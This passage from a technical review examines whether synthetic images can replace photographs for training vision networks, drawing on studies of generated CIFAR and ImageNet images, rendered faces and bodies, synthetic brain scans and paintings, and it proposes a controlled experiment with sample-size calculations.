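*Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* found the same one-way gap in 2023 with two generators trained on CIFAR-10 itself, a diffusion-type model called LSGM and a GAN called StyleGAN-XL. A classifier trained on photographs recognised 93.5% of LSGM's images and 98.7% of StyleGAN-XL's. Classifiers trained on the generated images scored 85.6% and 78.9% respectively on test photographs, compared with 91.8% for one trained on photographs. Networks also learned the generated sets faster, as if the task were easier. The study concludes that the main problem is a content gap, because generators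 leave out rare combinations such as a cat in water.

The evidence for this conclusion has two weaknesses. LSGM's images came without labels, so the researchers labelled them with another classifier and kept only those labelled with more than 80% confidence. They applied the same filter to StyleGAN-XL's images. The filter might discard pictures such as a cat in water, so it may itself have removed some of the variety. The researchers also assumed that a generator trained on real images has no appearance gap, but the later tests on texture and fine detail suggest that it can have one.

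### How many generated images equal a photograph

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly generated images lose value for someone who already has some photographs. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, from one of their tests. Training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs alone gave 74.2%. They then added either more photographs, images from a diffusion model trained only on the original 5,000, or images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

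| Images added | Photographs | Own generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 | 87.3 | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| 15,000 | 89.2 | 84.7 | 81.5 |
| 25,000 | – | 86.2 | 82.6 |

They summarised results like these in a formula. If b is the number of photographs at the start, r the number of photographs one might add, and g the number of generated images that would do as well, then

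g/b ≈ A · (K^(r/b) − 1)

A depends on the size of the starting set, and K sets how fast the number of generated images needed rises as there are more extra photographs to match. For the researchers' own generator and this starting set, A is 0.88 and K is 2.53. With these values, matching 5,000 extra photographs takes 6,700 generated images, as estimated earlier, matching 10,000 takes about 24,000, and matching 15,000 takes about 67,000.

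Matching extra photographs took somewhat more generated images than the formula predicts. About 10,000 generated images matched 5,000 extra photographs, and 25,000 were not enough to match 10,000 extra photographs. Wang and colleagues present the formula as rough guidance without a theoretical basis.

Which kind of generator worked better depended on the dataset. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, starting with 26,000 photographs, adding another 26,000 photographs raised accuracy from 62.8% to 75.5%. Adding 130,000 images from the team's own generator raised it to only 70.1%. With Stable Diffusion 3, accuracy reached 72.3% with 26,000 added images and 77.6% with 104,000, so matching the added photographs would take between one and four times as many of its images. CIFAR-10's classes are simple enough to learn from a few thousand small photographs, but ImageNet's pictures are far more varied,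 which gives an advantage to a generator that has already learned from a huge collection.

The researchers also used a network's features to measure how much images of the same class differed from each other. Photographs from the 100 classes scored 2.09, and images from the researchers' own generator, trained on the full set of 130,000 photographs, scored 1.17. The lower variety would explain why each further gain takes more generated images, since each new one is likely to resemble one already in the set.

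### Better prompts, missing originals and new scenes

Results with class-name prompts understate what generators can do, as Fan and colleagues found when they varied the prompts and settings. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tried detailed captions, which helped most with the generators that had done badly with class names. Using 100 captions per class five times each, instead of 500 different ones, worsened results most for the generators that relied most on captions.

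A language model can write the captions when there are no photographs to describe. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of 13,000 generated images for ten animal classes. Stable Diffusion 2 with one short prompt per class gave 59.9% accuracy on photographs, and Stable Diffusion 3 with varied captions from a language model gave 71.9%. The generator and its settings changed along with the prompts, so the captions may not account for the whole improvement. The difference shrank as the team added photographs. With 130 photographs the scores were 68.5% and 77.2%, and with 13,000 both were about 94%.

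A more basic limit, which Geng and colleagues acknowledge, is that retrieval works only if the generator's training data is available. A company may keep its collection secret, or privacy law may forbid sharing it. The alternative to generated images is then to have no images of the subject, and training on generated images works better than that. Wang and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 50 classes and tested it on 50 others, which it could recognise only through the meaning of their names. It scored 8.9%, and 39.2% after they added generated images of the missing classes, equal in number to the photographs.

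A generator might also combine things that nobody photographed together. Stable Diffusion was trained on images of cats and images of water, so it may be able to draw a cat in water even if a search for real examples finds hardly any. Geng and colleagues consider this the most promising way for synthetic images to outperform retrieved ones, and cite research suggesting that generators may be better at new combinations than classifiers trained on the same data.

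The evidence so far is mixed on whether training on images of unusual combinations helps. Tian and colleagues had a language model write captions that put ImageNet's classes in random places, producing scenes such as a blue whale on a football field. With an earlier version of their training method, these captions led to 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% when another language model chose plausible backgrounds. They think the odd captions were too far from anything the generator had learned. But prompts that just listed a class and a random place, written without a language model, led to 75.4%, so the strange combinations may not have caused the lower accuracy. The tests did not focus on photographs of unusual combinations, where such training images would be most likely to help.

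## Systems trained on synthetic images that work on real ones

Models trained on generated images have mostly done worse than models trained on photographs in direct comparisons, but models may do better with other kinds of synthetic images or on other tasks. The strongest successes use rendered images and involve faces, bodies, brain scans or paintings. All of them also used real data at some stage, and what they prove depends on when they used it.

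### Faces

Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) trained networks on rendered faces and tested them on photographs. Their work is unrelated to the ImageNet experiment of Sariyildiz and colleagues, although both papers' titles begin with *Fake it till you make it*.

Their program starts from an average head, a mesh of 7,667 points, and reshapes it using a statistical model built from scans of 511 people. It adds one of about 27,000 expressions, skin from one of 200 scans, and one of 512 hairstyles, some with 100,000 or more strands. It then adds clothes and lights the head with one of 448 panoramic photographs, which also serves as the background. The program makes these choices independently of one another, which sometimes produces odd combinations, such as a feminine face with a beard. The team rendered 100,000 images in 48 hours on 150 graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $7,200.

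The networks had two tasks. In face parsing, they labelled every pixel as skin, nose, upper lip and so on. In landmark localisation, they found 68 points such as the corners of the eyes. For comparison, the team trained the same networks on photographs from the same collection as each test's images.

| Real test | Measure | Renders | Photographs | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen (parsing) | F1, higher is better | 92.0 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
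| LaPa (parsing) | F1, higher is better | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| 300W common (landmarks) | Error, lower is better | 3.09 | 3.37 | 2.72 |
| 300W challenging (landmarks) | Error, lower is better | 4.86 | 5.77 | 4.52 |
| 300W private (landmarks) | Failures in per cent | 0.50 | 1.17 | 0.17 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score. The landmark error is the average distance between predicted and true points, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. An image counts as a failure if its error exceeds 10%.

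Models trained on renders beat models trained on photographs on four of the five tests, even though the photographs came from the same collections as the test images. The renders far outnumbered the training photographs (100,000, against 2,000 in Helen and about 18,000 in LaPa), so the result doesn't show that a single render is more useful than a single photograph. But it is good evidence that synthetic images can be enough for these tasks.

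Without augmentation, the error from training on renders rose from 4.86 to 7.87 on the challenging landmark test, well above the 5.77 from training on photographs. Wood and colleagues explain that renders lack the imperfections of real pictures, which augmentation can imitate by adding blur and noise and changing the brightness.

The team also needed some human labels, because annotators and the renderer place certain points differently. When a head turns, for example, the renderer keeps the jaw points fixed to the same places on the 3D head, while annotators follow the visible outline of the face. The team trained a small second network to convert the predicted points to the annotators' convention. Its only input was coordinates, but it had to learn from human labels of real photographs. Without it, the error on the common landmark test was 5.61 instead of 3.09. Most of that difference probably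 comes from the change in convention, although a network of this kind might also correct some genuine mistakes.

### Depth and surface direction

Synthetic labels can be more accurate than real ones for depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. People can't estimate the depth of every pixel in a photograph by eye, so researchers measure it with sensors or reconstruct it from several cameras. These methods often fail on hair, glasses and other thin, shiny or transparent things, whereas a renderer can record the distance to a single strand of hair.

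*DAViD* (Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues, 2025) describes how three leading systems use this advantage. Depth Anything V2 (2024) estimates depth in all kinds of photographs. Its developers trained a large "teacher" network on 595,000 synthetic images, used it to estimate depth in 62 million unlabelled photographs, and then trained smaller "student" networks on those photographs and estimates. Depth Pro learned first from real images with noisy labels, then from synthetic images with exact ones. Sapiens, which specialises in people, learned general features from 300 million photographs before it learned depth from 500,000 synthetic images.

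All three systems get exact labels from synthetic images and most of the variety in their training data from photographs. They show that synthetic labels can be good enough for depth estimation, but not that synthetic images can teach a network everything it needs.

Saleh and colleagues rendered 300,000 images of faces, upper bodies and whole bodies, and trained networks on them without the large collections of photographs. The networks estimate depth and surface direction (which way each visible surface faces), and separate people from the background. The table compares their larger network with the largest version of Sapiens, which has about six times as many parameters. Lower values are better throughout.

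| Real test | Depth error, renders only | Depth error, Sapiens | Direction error, renders only | Direction error, Sapiens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.140 | 0.158 | 17.2° | 16.0° |
| Upper bodies | 0.283 | 0.204 | 14.0° | 10.7° |
| Whole bodies | 0.334 | 0.266 | 14.6° | 11.5° |
| Two people interacting | 0.072 | 0.095 | 15.4° | 12.1° |

Saleh and colleagues say their networks perform as well as Sapiens. That is fair for depth, where each does better on two of the four tests, but Sapiens estimates surface direction more accurately on all four, by one to three degrees. The tests are also narrow, since the first three show the same four people.

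Part of the remaining error may come from the test labels, which miss wrinkles and other fine details. When Saleh and colleagues blurred their network's output, its error in surface direction fell, so the test had been counting detail missing from the labels as error. But it fell by less than 0.1 degrees, so the missing detail can't explain a gap of three degrees. The extra photographs, the larger network, or both may account for the rest. Synthetic labels can't be the reason, because Sapiens also learned surface direction from synthetic images.

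A third task is separating people from the background. Saleh and colleagues trained the same network on either their renders or photographs from P3M, a portrait collection. On one set of P3M's test photographs, the total error was 14.8 after training on renders and 12.3 after training on photographs. Training on renders first and then on photographs reduced it to 9.1. The photographs had an advantage because their labels followed the same conventions as the test labels, for instance on whether an object in someone's hand counts as part of the person.

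### Brain scans

Synthetic brain scans don't have to look realistic to train a network that works on real ones. An MRI scanner's settings determine how bright each tissue appears, so the fluid in the brain can be black in one scan and white in another. A network trained on one kind of scan often fails on another kind.

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained a network to outline brain structures in scans of any kind. They started from label maps, three-dimensional images that give the name of the structure at every point but contain no brightness values. For each training image, their program

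1. picks a label map and bends, stretches and rotates it at random,
2. picks a random average brightness μ_k and a random spread σ_k for each structure k,
3. gives every point in structure k a brightness drawn from a normal distribution with that average and spread,
4. adds a gradual change in brightness across the image, then blurs it and lowers its resolution by a random amount.

The average brightness values can fall anywhere between black and white, which means many of these brain images could not have come from a real scanner. The network has to recover the label map from each image. Because brightness doesn't reliably identify a structure, the network has to rely on shape and position.

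The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the true region, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect match scores 1. The table compares the network with two alternatives. The first is a network of the same design trained on real T1 scans, a common type of MRI. The second is SIFA, a method that adapts a network to each new kind of scan using unlabelled examples.

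| Real test scans | Synthetic images | Real T1 scans | SIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, from the collection with hand-drawn training labels | 0.88 | 0.91 | – |
| T1, eight people from another collection | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| T1, from seven other collections | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| T2, another type of MRI | 0.86 | – | 0.82 |
| FLAIR, another type of MRI | 0.78 | – | 0.73 |
| CT, which uses X-rays | 0.76 | – | 0.62 |

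Training on real scans gave better results when the test scans came from the same collection, and training on synthetic scans gave slightly better results elsewhere. The first two rows are the most reliable because people drew their reference outlines by hand. Software produced most of the other outlines, and Billot and colleagues treat all scores above 0.85 against those software-made outlines as equally good.

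More realistic training images made the results worse here, as they had with the factory parts. When the team retrained the network for each kind of scan, using synthetic images that matched the real scans in brightness and resolution, the average score fell by 0.026.

This is the clearest refutation so far of the claim that synthetic images can never suffice. The network learned only from images that a short program filled with random values, although the anatomy in them came from real people. Experts drew 20 of the 1,020 training label maps by hand, and software traced the rest from real scans. Training on a single map gave scores between 0.68 and 0.80, and on most tests the score levelled off at five maps. Adding the thousand automatic maps, many of them from older people and patients, helped with unusual brains. It raised the score by 0.047 for the 30 people in one collection who had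 the largest fluid-filled cavities.

### Paintings

*SynGallery* compares renders of paintings with the photographs they were made from. The task is to identify a work in the collection of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York from a visitor's snapshot. The museum's 397,121 catalogue photographs show its exhibits from the front under studio lighting, while visitors take pictures from the side, under gallery lights and sometimes through glass.

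The researchers took catalogue photographs of 4,898 paintings, placed each one in a virtual gallery and rendered it from five angles. The program chose the frame, lights, walls and floor at random. A network trained on the renders or the photographs identifies a snapshot by finding the most similar images in the museum's catalogue.

| Training images | Paintings identified (%) | All exhibits identified (%) | Score with distractors |
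|---|---|---|---|
| 12,403 photographs of the same paintings | 70.3 | 52.1 | 28.8 |
| 12,403 renders | 75.0 | 54.9 | 32.8 |
| 24,490 renders | 75.7 | 56.6 | 34.4 |
| All 397,121 photographs | 72.3 | 54.6 | 36.0 |

The last column adds 18,316 pictures of things outside the museum's collection. Any answer about one of these is wrong, so the score falls if the network is more confident about them than about the museum's exhibits. Training on the full set of photographs scored higher here than training on the renders, possibly because the renders contain only paintings and so gave the network less training in telling apart things like statues and furniture. Training on all the photographs and all the renders together scored 38.5, higher than either alone.

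The results for paintings rest on only 148 snapshots. Training on the 24,490 renders gave 112 correct answers, and training on the full set of photographs gave 107. With equal numbers of training images, the difference was seven. The renders also did better across all 1,003 exhibit snapshots, which makes their advantage more credible, but they beat the full set of photographs by only about 20 pictures.

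Most of the benefit came from showing each painting from several angles. With only the frontal view, the main painting score (which also takes confidence into account) fell from 74.4 to 68.6, close to the 67.2 for photographs of the same paintings. That version also had only a fifth as many images, but using three angles did almost as well as using five, with three fifths as many images. Randomising the gallery made little difference. Imitating a phone camera lowered the score, by 2.9 points for motion blur and 3.8 for a combination of blur, noise, lower resolution and compression. The researchers think these effects destroy the brushwork and small details that distinguish one painting from another.

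Training on renders worked better than training on the same number of photographs. But every render contains a catalogue photograph, so the result can't show that synthetic images work without real ones. All the information about the painting came from that photograph, and rendering added only how a flat picture looks from the side. A painting seen at an angle looks mostly like the same photograph stretched by perspective, so warping the catalogue images might have achieved some of the same gain.

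### Where the real data came in

All of these systems used real data in some form, and the table shows where. The entry for Depth Anything V2 is based on Saleh and colleagues' description of it.

| System | Real material inside the synthetic images | Network first trained on photographs | Other real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Wood and colleagues) | Head scans, skin textures, expressions fitted to photographs, panoramas | Unclear | Human labels for converting landmarks and face regions |
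| People (Saleh and colleagues) | Body and face scans, recorded poses, panoramas | Unclear | None mentioned for training on renders |
| Depth Anything V2 | Unclear | Yes | 62 million unlabelled photographs |
| Brain scans (Billot and colleagues) | Shapes of real brains | No | Scans of seven people for tuning |
| Paintings (*SynGallery*) | Catalogue photographs | Yes | Photographs for tuning, and a catalogue to search |

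A renderer needs information about the world from some source, so using scanned shapes and textures does not count against the claim that synthetic images can suffice. The scans do matter to anyone who wants to avoid collecting personal data. Wood and colleagues still had to scan 511 people, though that is far fewer than the number whose photographs appear in a large web collection.

Tuning on real images can add less information than expected. Billot and colleagues trained their network twice for 300,000 steps and saved a version every 10,000 steps, for a total of 60. Choosing one of them by its score on real scans can add at most log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. They also used real scans to set the ranges of brightness, noise and deformation, which adds more. Even a few bits can affect performance. Choosing between a wide and a narrow range of brightness takes one bit, and in their experiments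 the narrowest range lowered the average score by 0.021. The tuning scans included no FLAIR or CT scans, so the network's success on those can't come from settings tuned specifically for them.

Earlier training on photographs could change the conclusion most. Wood and colleagues do not give their networks' starting weights in the main text, but the software library they cite for face parsing loads weights trained on ImageNet photographs unless the user turns this off. Saleh and colleagues describe their network's design but not its starting weights. They trained it in very small steps, which weakly suggests earlier training, because small steps usually suit a network that has already been trained. If these networks did start from weights trained on photographs, both systems would still count as synthetic-only training in the usual sense, but they would no longer show that a network can learn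 to analyse faces from renders alone.

### Starting from photographs

Some experiments measure how much a network's earlier training on photographs contributes. In *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, Hinterstoisser, Lepetit and colleagues (2017) froze the early layers of detectors, which had been trained on photographs, and trained only the remaining layers on simple renders. The detectors worked much better on photographs than when training on renders also changed the early layers. That training had replaced useful features with ones that suited only renders.

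Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Synthetic-to-Real Generalization*, used a less strict version of the same idea. They let the whole network change but penalised it when its responses moved away from those of a fixed copy trained on ImageNet, which also improved accuracy on real images. In both experiments, the network learned visual features from photographs and used the synthetic images mainly to learn which features went with which label.

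A recent example with generated images also depends on earlier training. *Lacking Data?* (Durand, Foucher and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to count muskoxen, large Arctic animals that few people have photographed from directly above. The team used DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model, to generate aerial views of herds, then discarded 84% of the images because the animals had merged into blobs, looked like rocks or appeared from the wrong angle. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, they trained one detector on 96 generated images and another on 96 real ones, and tested both on 996 aerial photographs.

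The detector trained on generated images found 80% of the muskoxen, and 87% of its detections were correct, compared with 85% and 94% for the one trained on photographs. The photographs were larger and contained more than twice as many animals, so the two training sets were not equivalent image for image. Adding generated images beyond 96 brought no significant improvement. A detector trained on 96 of each found 93% of the animals, but the overall gain over photographs alone was not statistically significant.

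For a rare species, a detector that finds four in five animals without any labelled photographs could be a useful start. The test was easier than a real survey, however, because Durand and colleagues scored only patches of the photographs that contained muskoxen. On a real flight, most of the ground would be empty, and the detector could mistake rocks there for animals. The result also depends on the photographs in ImageNet and whatever photographs DALL-E 2 learned from.

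### Learning to see without photographs

Other researchers have tried the reverse, teaching a network general features without photographs and then using real images to teach it the task. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, used fractals, patterns that repeat a similar structure at different scales. To draw one, a program starts with a point x and repeatedly replaces it with

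A_i x + b_i

where it picks i at random each time from a short list of matrices A_i and shifts b_i. The points it visits form the picture. Each list defines a class, and slightly changing its numbers gives more examples of that class. The network learns to tell the classes apart, so the labels come from the formula and require no human work.

The network first learned to distinguish fractals, then trained on labelled photographs. On some tests, but not all, it did better than networks that had started from ImageNet or from a large collection of photographed places. Learning to distinguish fractals had prepared the network to learn about objects, even though the fractals showed no real ones.

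In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained models on images from several simple random processes, including overlapping shapes of random size and colour, and on images from untrained generators with random parameters. The images did not have to look realistic, but they worked better if they were varied and shared some structure with real images.

In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues trained a network only on images made by programs of this kind. The network classifies a photograph by finding the most similar examples in a database of labelled photographs. On ImageNet, it came within 10% of a network trained on photographs of places, and it did better than that network at telling flower species apart.

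These experiments are strong evidence that a network can learn much of what it needs to process an image without having seen a photograph. They don't show that it can learn categories that way, because the networks still learned what a flower or a bus looks like from labelled photographs. Together with the frozen detectors, they show that a system can do without photographs for either the general features or the task labels, but not that it can do without them for both at once. When Tang and Jia tried to do without them for both, their networks got no more than 43% of the photographs right in the main runs.

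### Why faces, scans and geometry come first

The brain-scan network succeeded in both halves at once. Some of the robot's detectors that Tobin and colleagues trained from random values did too, in a simpler setting. Several features of these tasks probably made them easier than recognising ImageNet's thousand classes.

The training images for these systems cover a narrow range of content. Nearly every face has two eyes above a nose and a mouth, so scans of a few hundred people capture much of how faces vary, and a program can mix the scans to fill in the rest. No comparable set of measurements exists for chairs, because designers keep inventing new shapes. The factory parts that Araya-Martinez and colleagues rendered vary even less than faces.

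We also know fairly well what determines how an MRI scan looks. Brightness depends mainly on the tissue and the scanner's settings, and a program can cover all the possibilities by choosing brightness at random. The look of a photograph depends on materials, lighting, weather and camera processing, whose effects are much harder to cover.

The labels also often follow directly from shape. Once a renderer has placed a surface, it can compute the surface's depth and direction without human judgement. Whether something counts as a chair, however, depends on how people use the word, which can't be determined from a 3D model. Where shape labels do depend on human habit, as with the jaw points and the objects in people's hands, systems trained on renders were less accurate until real labels corrected them.

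Real training data for these tasks also tends to be inaccurate or scarce, because depth sensors make mistakes and outlining a brain by hand takes an expert. It is much harder for synthetic data to beat ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs. Some of synthetic data's success in geometry may therefore be due to the poor quality of the real labels.

Even within these narrow subjects, networks fail on things missing from their synthetic training images. The networks of Saleh and colleagues sometimes predict a bump in the surface where there is only a tattoo or a printed pattern. When an adult's hand holds a baby, the depth network places the hand much too close to the camera, apparently because it has learned that hands are smaller than faces. Billot and colleagues found that their scores fell by 0.039 on average when they stopped adding simulated lesions to the training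 brains, with the largest losses on scans of older people. Researchers who know what is missing can often add it, as Billot and colleagues did with the lesions. Experts can list most of what might be missing for faces and brains, but nobody can do this in advance for a category as broad as "vehicle".

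## An experiment that would decide the question

The brain-scan network's success settled the question for outlining brain structures. Tang and Jia's poor results on photographs count only against the renders and training methods they used, and no number of such failures can prove that synthetic images will never be enough.

### What it would take to prove impossibility

In principle, synthetic images could suffice for any task that photographs can teach. A digital photograph is an array of numbers, so a program that outputs random arrays could by chance produce an exact copy of a photographic dataset such as ImageNet, and training on the copy would work as well as training on the original. People who claim that synthetic images can never suffice for a task presumably mean that nobody can make good enough images by practical means without already having photographs that cover the task. That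 may be true of some tasks. Proving it would take either a mathematical argument about what the people making the images can know and compute, or a specific cue that recognition depends on and that no practical program can reproduce.

It is hard to show that a particular cue is to blame for the gap. Suppose networks need the faint translucency of real skin. A model trained on photographs should then get worse if we remove the translucency from both its training and test photographs, and a model trained on renders should improve if we add it to the renders. But if a program can add it convincingly, the cue is no longer an obstacle. The best evidence for impossibility would be a cue that closes the gap when people copy it from photographs into renders, but that nobody has managed to compute. Even then, someone might later find a way to compute it.

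### Five explanations for the same drop

A missing cue is only one possible reason for low accuracy on photographs. The table lists this reason and four others, with examples from a network that learns to recognise household objects.

| Explanation | Example | Effect of adding more of the same images | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cue | No render has a real camera's noise | Error stops falling | Training on twins works less well than training on the photographs they copy, and adding the cue cures it |
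| Poor coverage | No rendered mug lies on its side | Error stops falling | Training on twins works as well as training on photographs, and errors cluster on things the other renders never show |
| Inefficiency | Most renders repeat what others already show | Error keeps falling | Quantity alone closes the gap |
| Wrong labels | The program labels some bowls as mugs | Error stops falling | Relabelling the same images cures it |
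| Ordinary dataset shift | The test homes are darker than any in the training images | Error stops falling | Training on photographs from elsewhere works just as badly |

Several of these explanations can be true of one dataset. A plateau like the one Tang and Jia found rules out very little, because four of the five explanations predict it and a network that is too small can also cause it. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) treats a gap as a sign that the simulation's camera model or 3D scene leaves something out. That covers missing cues and poor coverage, but a gap can also come from the labels or from ordinary differences between places.

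### Crossing appearance with content

Nobody has run the full experiment proposed here. The task is to recognise household objects on tables and shelves, chosen because people can buy such objects, scan them and arrange them by hand.

The core of the design is four training sets of equal size, with the same classes:

| | Scenes found in real homes | Scenes invented by a program |
|---|---|---|
| **Real appearance** | Photographs of the scenes as found | Photographs of scenes that people build to the program's instructions |
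| **Synthetic appearance** | Digital twins of those photographs | Renders of the invented scenes |

Researchers don't usually build and photograph invented scenes, because somebody has to arrange each one by hand, such as by laying a mug on its side behind a cereal box. Passing renders through a generator trained on photographs is easier, and Lim and colleagues did this with their streets. However, the generator adds information from its training photographs and can change what the picture shows. Photographing physical versions of the scenes avoids both problems.

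All four sets are needed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that training on photographs of real homes gives 90% accuracy on the real test, training on their twins gives 84%, training on photographs of invented scenes gives 86%, and training on renders of invented scenes gives 75%. Changing only the appearance lowers accuracy by 6 points, changing only the content lowers it by 4, and changing both lowers it by 15. The extra 5 points appear only when both change. Someone who compared only the photographs of real homes with the renders of invented scenes would see the 15-point drop but couldn't tell how much of it came from appearance, content or the combination.

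The twins must be accurate, or errors in their content will be mistaken for errors in their appearance. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, the visible parts of the twin's cars measured 3.4 by 1.4 metres, compared with 4.0 by 1.8 metres for real ones. Rebuilding the twin's objects at their real size and with a realistic density of laser points raised average precision for cars from about 0.56 to 0.63.

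One way to look for such errors is to run a single trained model on each photograph and its twin and compare the results object by object. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, propose a measure of this kind and demonstrate it on rocks in images of lunar terrain. If the model finds a mug in the photograph but misses it in the twin, a person can compare the two and judge whether the rendered mug is in the wrong place or just looks wrong. Twins also help with labels, because the outlines computed from the 3D scene fit both the photograph and the render.

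A fifth training set, the photo-to-photo control, contains photographs taken in other homes with another camera. Comparing it with the renders would show whether renders are better training data than photographs of other people's homes, which a company with no pictures of its customers' homes would want to know. Generated images have no exact twins, so the retrieval baseline replaces the twin comparison for them.

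### Starting weights, quantities and tests

The experiment should train each network once from random starting values and once from weights learned on photographs. The first run is needed to tell whether a success depended on features learned from photographs, as it did in *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*.

Photographing and copying a thousand scenes from ten positions each would give 10,000 matched pairs, which is probably near the limit of what a team could afford. Renders of invented scenes have no such limit, so the experiment can use from 1,000 to 100,000 or more to test whether the error levels off at a transfer floor. Mikami and colleagues doubled the number of renders step by step from 1,000 and fitted their formula to the logarithms of the errors. Curves with quite different floors can fit almost the same points, so a single estimate of the floor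 is not enough.

To get an interval for the floor, we can refit the curve a thousand times, each time drawing training runs and test photographs at random with replacement, and keep the middle 95% of the estimated floors. If this interval runs from 0% to 12%, the experiment has not shown that there is a floor. We can also fit the curve without the largest training set and check whether it predicts the error at that size.

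There should be at least three real test sets: new homes with the original camera, new homes with a different camera, and homes in another country. Nobody should look at the results on any of them until every setting is fixed, because settings chosen to suit one set of images can do worse on others. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* used real validation frames to help choose its improvements. Those that corrected systematic differences between the twin and the real site typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of their gain on the test, but choices that suited the few objects in a validation set lowered the test score.

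Hofmeijer and colleagues call it an open question why a handful of real images often helps so much. They suggest several possible causes, including inaccurate models of the sensor or scene, misleading patterns found only in synthetic images, and the wrong mix of objects, and call for controlled experiments to separate them. The design could partly do this by adding different sets of fifty photographs to the same renders. Photographs of empty rooms taken with the test camera would mainly teach the network about the camera, while photographs of the right objects taken with a different camera would mainly teach it about the objects.

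### How close counts as equal

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two models are equally good. A lack of evidence doesn't show that they are equal, because a test on twenty photographs would probably provide little evidence even if the models differed. A non-inferiority test starts instead from the assumption that the model trained on synthetic images is worse by at least a certain margin. Researchers can then claim parity only if the results provide strong evidence against that assumption.

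The researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, or they could pick one that gives the answer they want. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) used a related test, for equivalence in both directions, to compare two networks that classify images of the digestive tract. Its margin was three percentage points, on the grounds that a specialist reviews the output and would not care about a smaller difference. The paper also gives the smallest margin at which the two networks would have counted as equivalent, so readers can check the result against a stricter margin.

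The margin largely determines how many test photographs the experiment needs. If the models are in truth equally good, the number is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · d / δ²

where δ is the margin and d is the share of photographs that exactly one of the two models gets right. Photographs that both get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. For a 5% risk of declaring parity when the synthetic-trained model is really a full margin worse, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of declaring parity when the models are equal (the test's power), z₂ is 0.842. Their sum, squared, is 6.18.

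If two models are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, exactly one of them is right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of photographs. For a margin of one point, n is then 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.01², or about 11,100 photographs. Each model would need the same number if they had separate test sets. But models trained for the same task tend to fail on the same hard photographs. If exactly one model is right on only 8% of photographs, about 4,950 shared photographs are enough.

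This number of photographs assumes that the models are exactly equal. If the synthetic-trained model is really half a point worse, which is still inside the margin, the test needs four times as many, or about 19,800.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that many comparisons of language models used test sets too small for the differences they reported. They estimated that one test with 147 items had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 5.3 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. They also warn that the significant differences found by small tests tend to be exaggerated. The painting test in *SynGallery* has 148 snapshots, which could establish parity to within about six points at best, even with only 8% disagreement.

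Comparing a new model with an old published score doesn't avoid the problem. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) describes a case where the old classifier had been tested on so few samples that even testing the new one on 100,000 would give a statistical power of only 62%. Both models should be tested on the same large test set.

The experiment also needs more photographs because those of the same home are not independent. A model that does poorly on a dim kitchen will do poorly on all ten pictures of it. If results within a home have a correlation of 0.1, taking ten photographs per home multiplies the required total by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 4,950 to about 9,400.

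The other source is training itself, because two networks trained on the same images from different random values will score differently. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each training set gets k runs. The variance of the difference in average accuracy, in squared points, is then roughly

10,000 · d/n + 2 × 0.5²/k

For 80% power with a one-point margin, this total can be at most about 0.16. With three runs or fewer, the second term alone exceeds that, so no number of test photographs would be enough. With ten runs, the second term falls to 0.05, and about 7,200 shared photographs are enough, before any correction for photographs of the same home.

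Requiring parity on all three test sets makes success even harder. If the results are independent and each test has 80% power, a model that is truly equal will pass all three only about half the time. Raising the power of each test to 93% increases that chance to about 80%.

### Reading the outcome

The table assumes that the confidence intervals are narrow enough to distinguish the outcomes.

| Result on the real tests | What it would show |
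|---|---|
| Renders of invented scenes match photographs, starting from random values | Synthetic images are sufficient for this task |
| They match only with photo-trained weights | Synthetic images can teach the labels, but these ones did not teach the general features |
| Twins match photographs, but renders of invented scenes do not | The program invents the wrong scenes, and better rendering would not help much |
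| Photographs of invented scenes match those of real homes, but twins do not | The fault is in the appearance, and a search for the missing cue is worthwhile |
| Twins and photographs of invented scenes both fall short | Appearance and content both matter |
| Photographs from other homes do as badly as renders | Ordinary dataset shift could account for the whole loss |
| Renders fall short at 10,000 images but match at 100,000 | Each render teaches less than a photograph, but quantity makes up for it |
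| Renders level off well above the error for photographs | These renders have a floor with this network, and a larger network or a different renderer might lower it |

A confidence interval that includes both no difference and a loss of several points would leave the question open. It should not count as a success for synthetic images just because the difference was not significant.

### Parts that researchers have already run

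The closest existing experiment uses X-rays. Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms*, started with 366 real hip X-rays of six donated bodies and a CT scan of each body. For each X-ray, they worked out where the machine had been, then used the CT scan to compute an image of the same body from that position. The real and computed images in each pair showed the same anatomy from the same angle and had the same labels, so they differed only in appearance.

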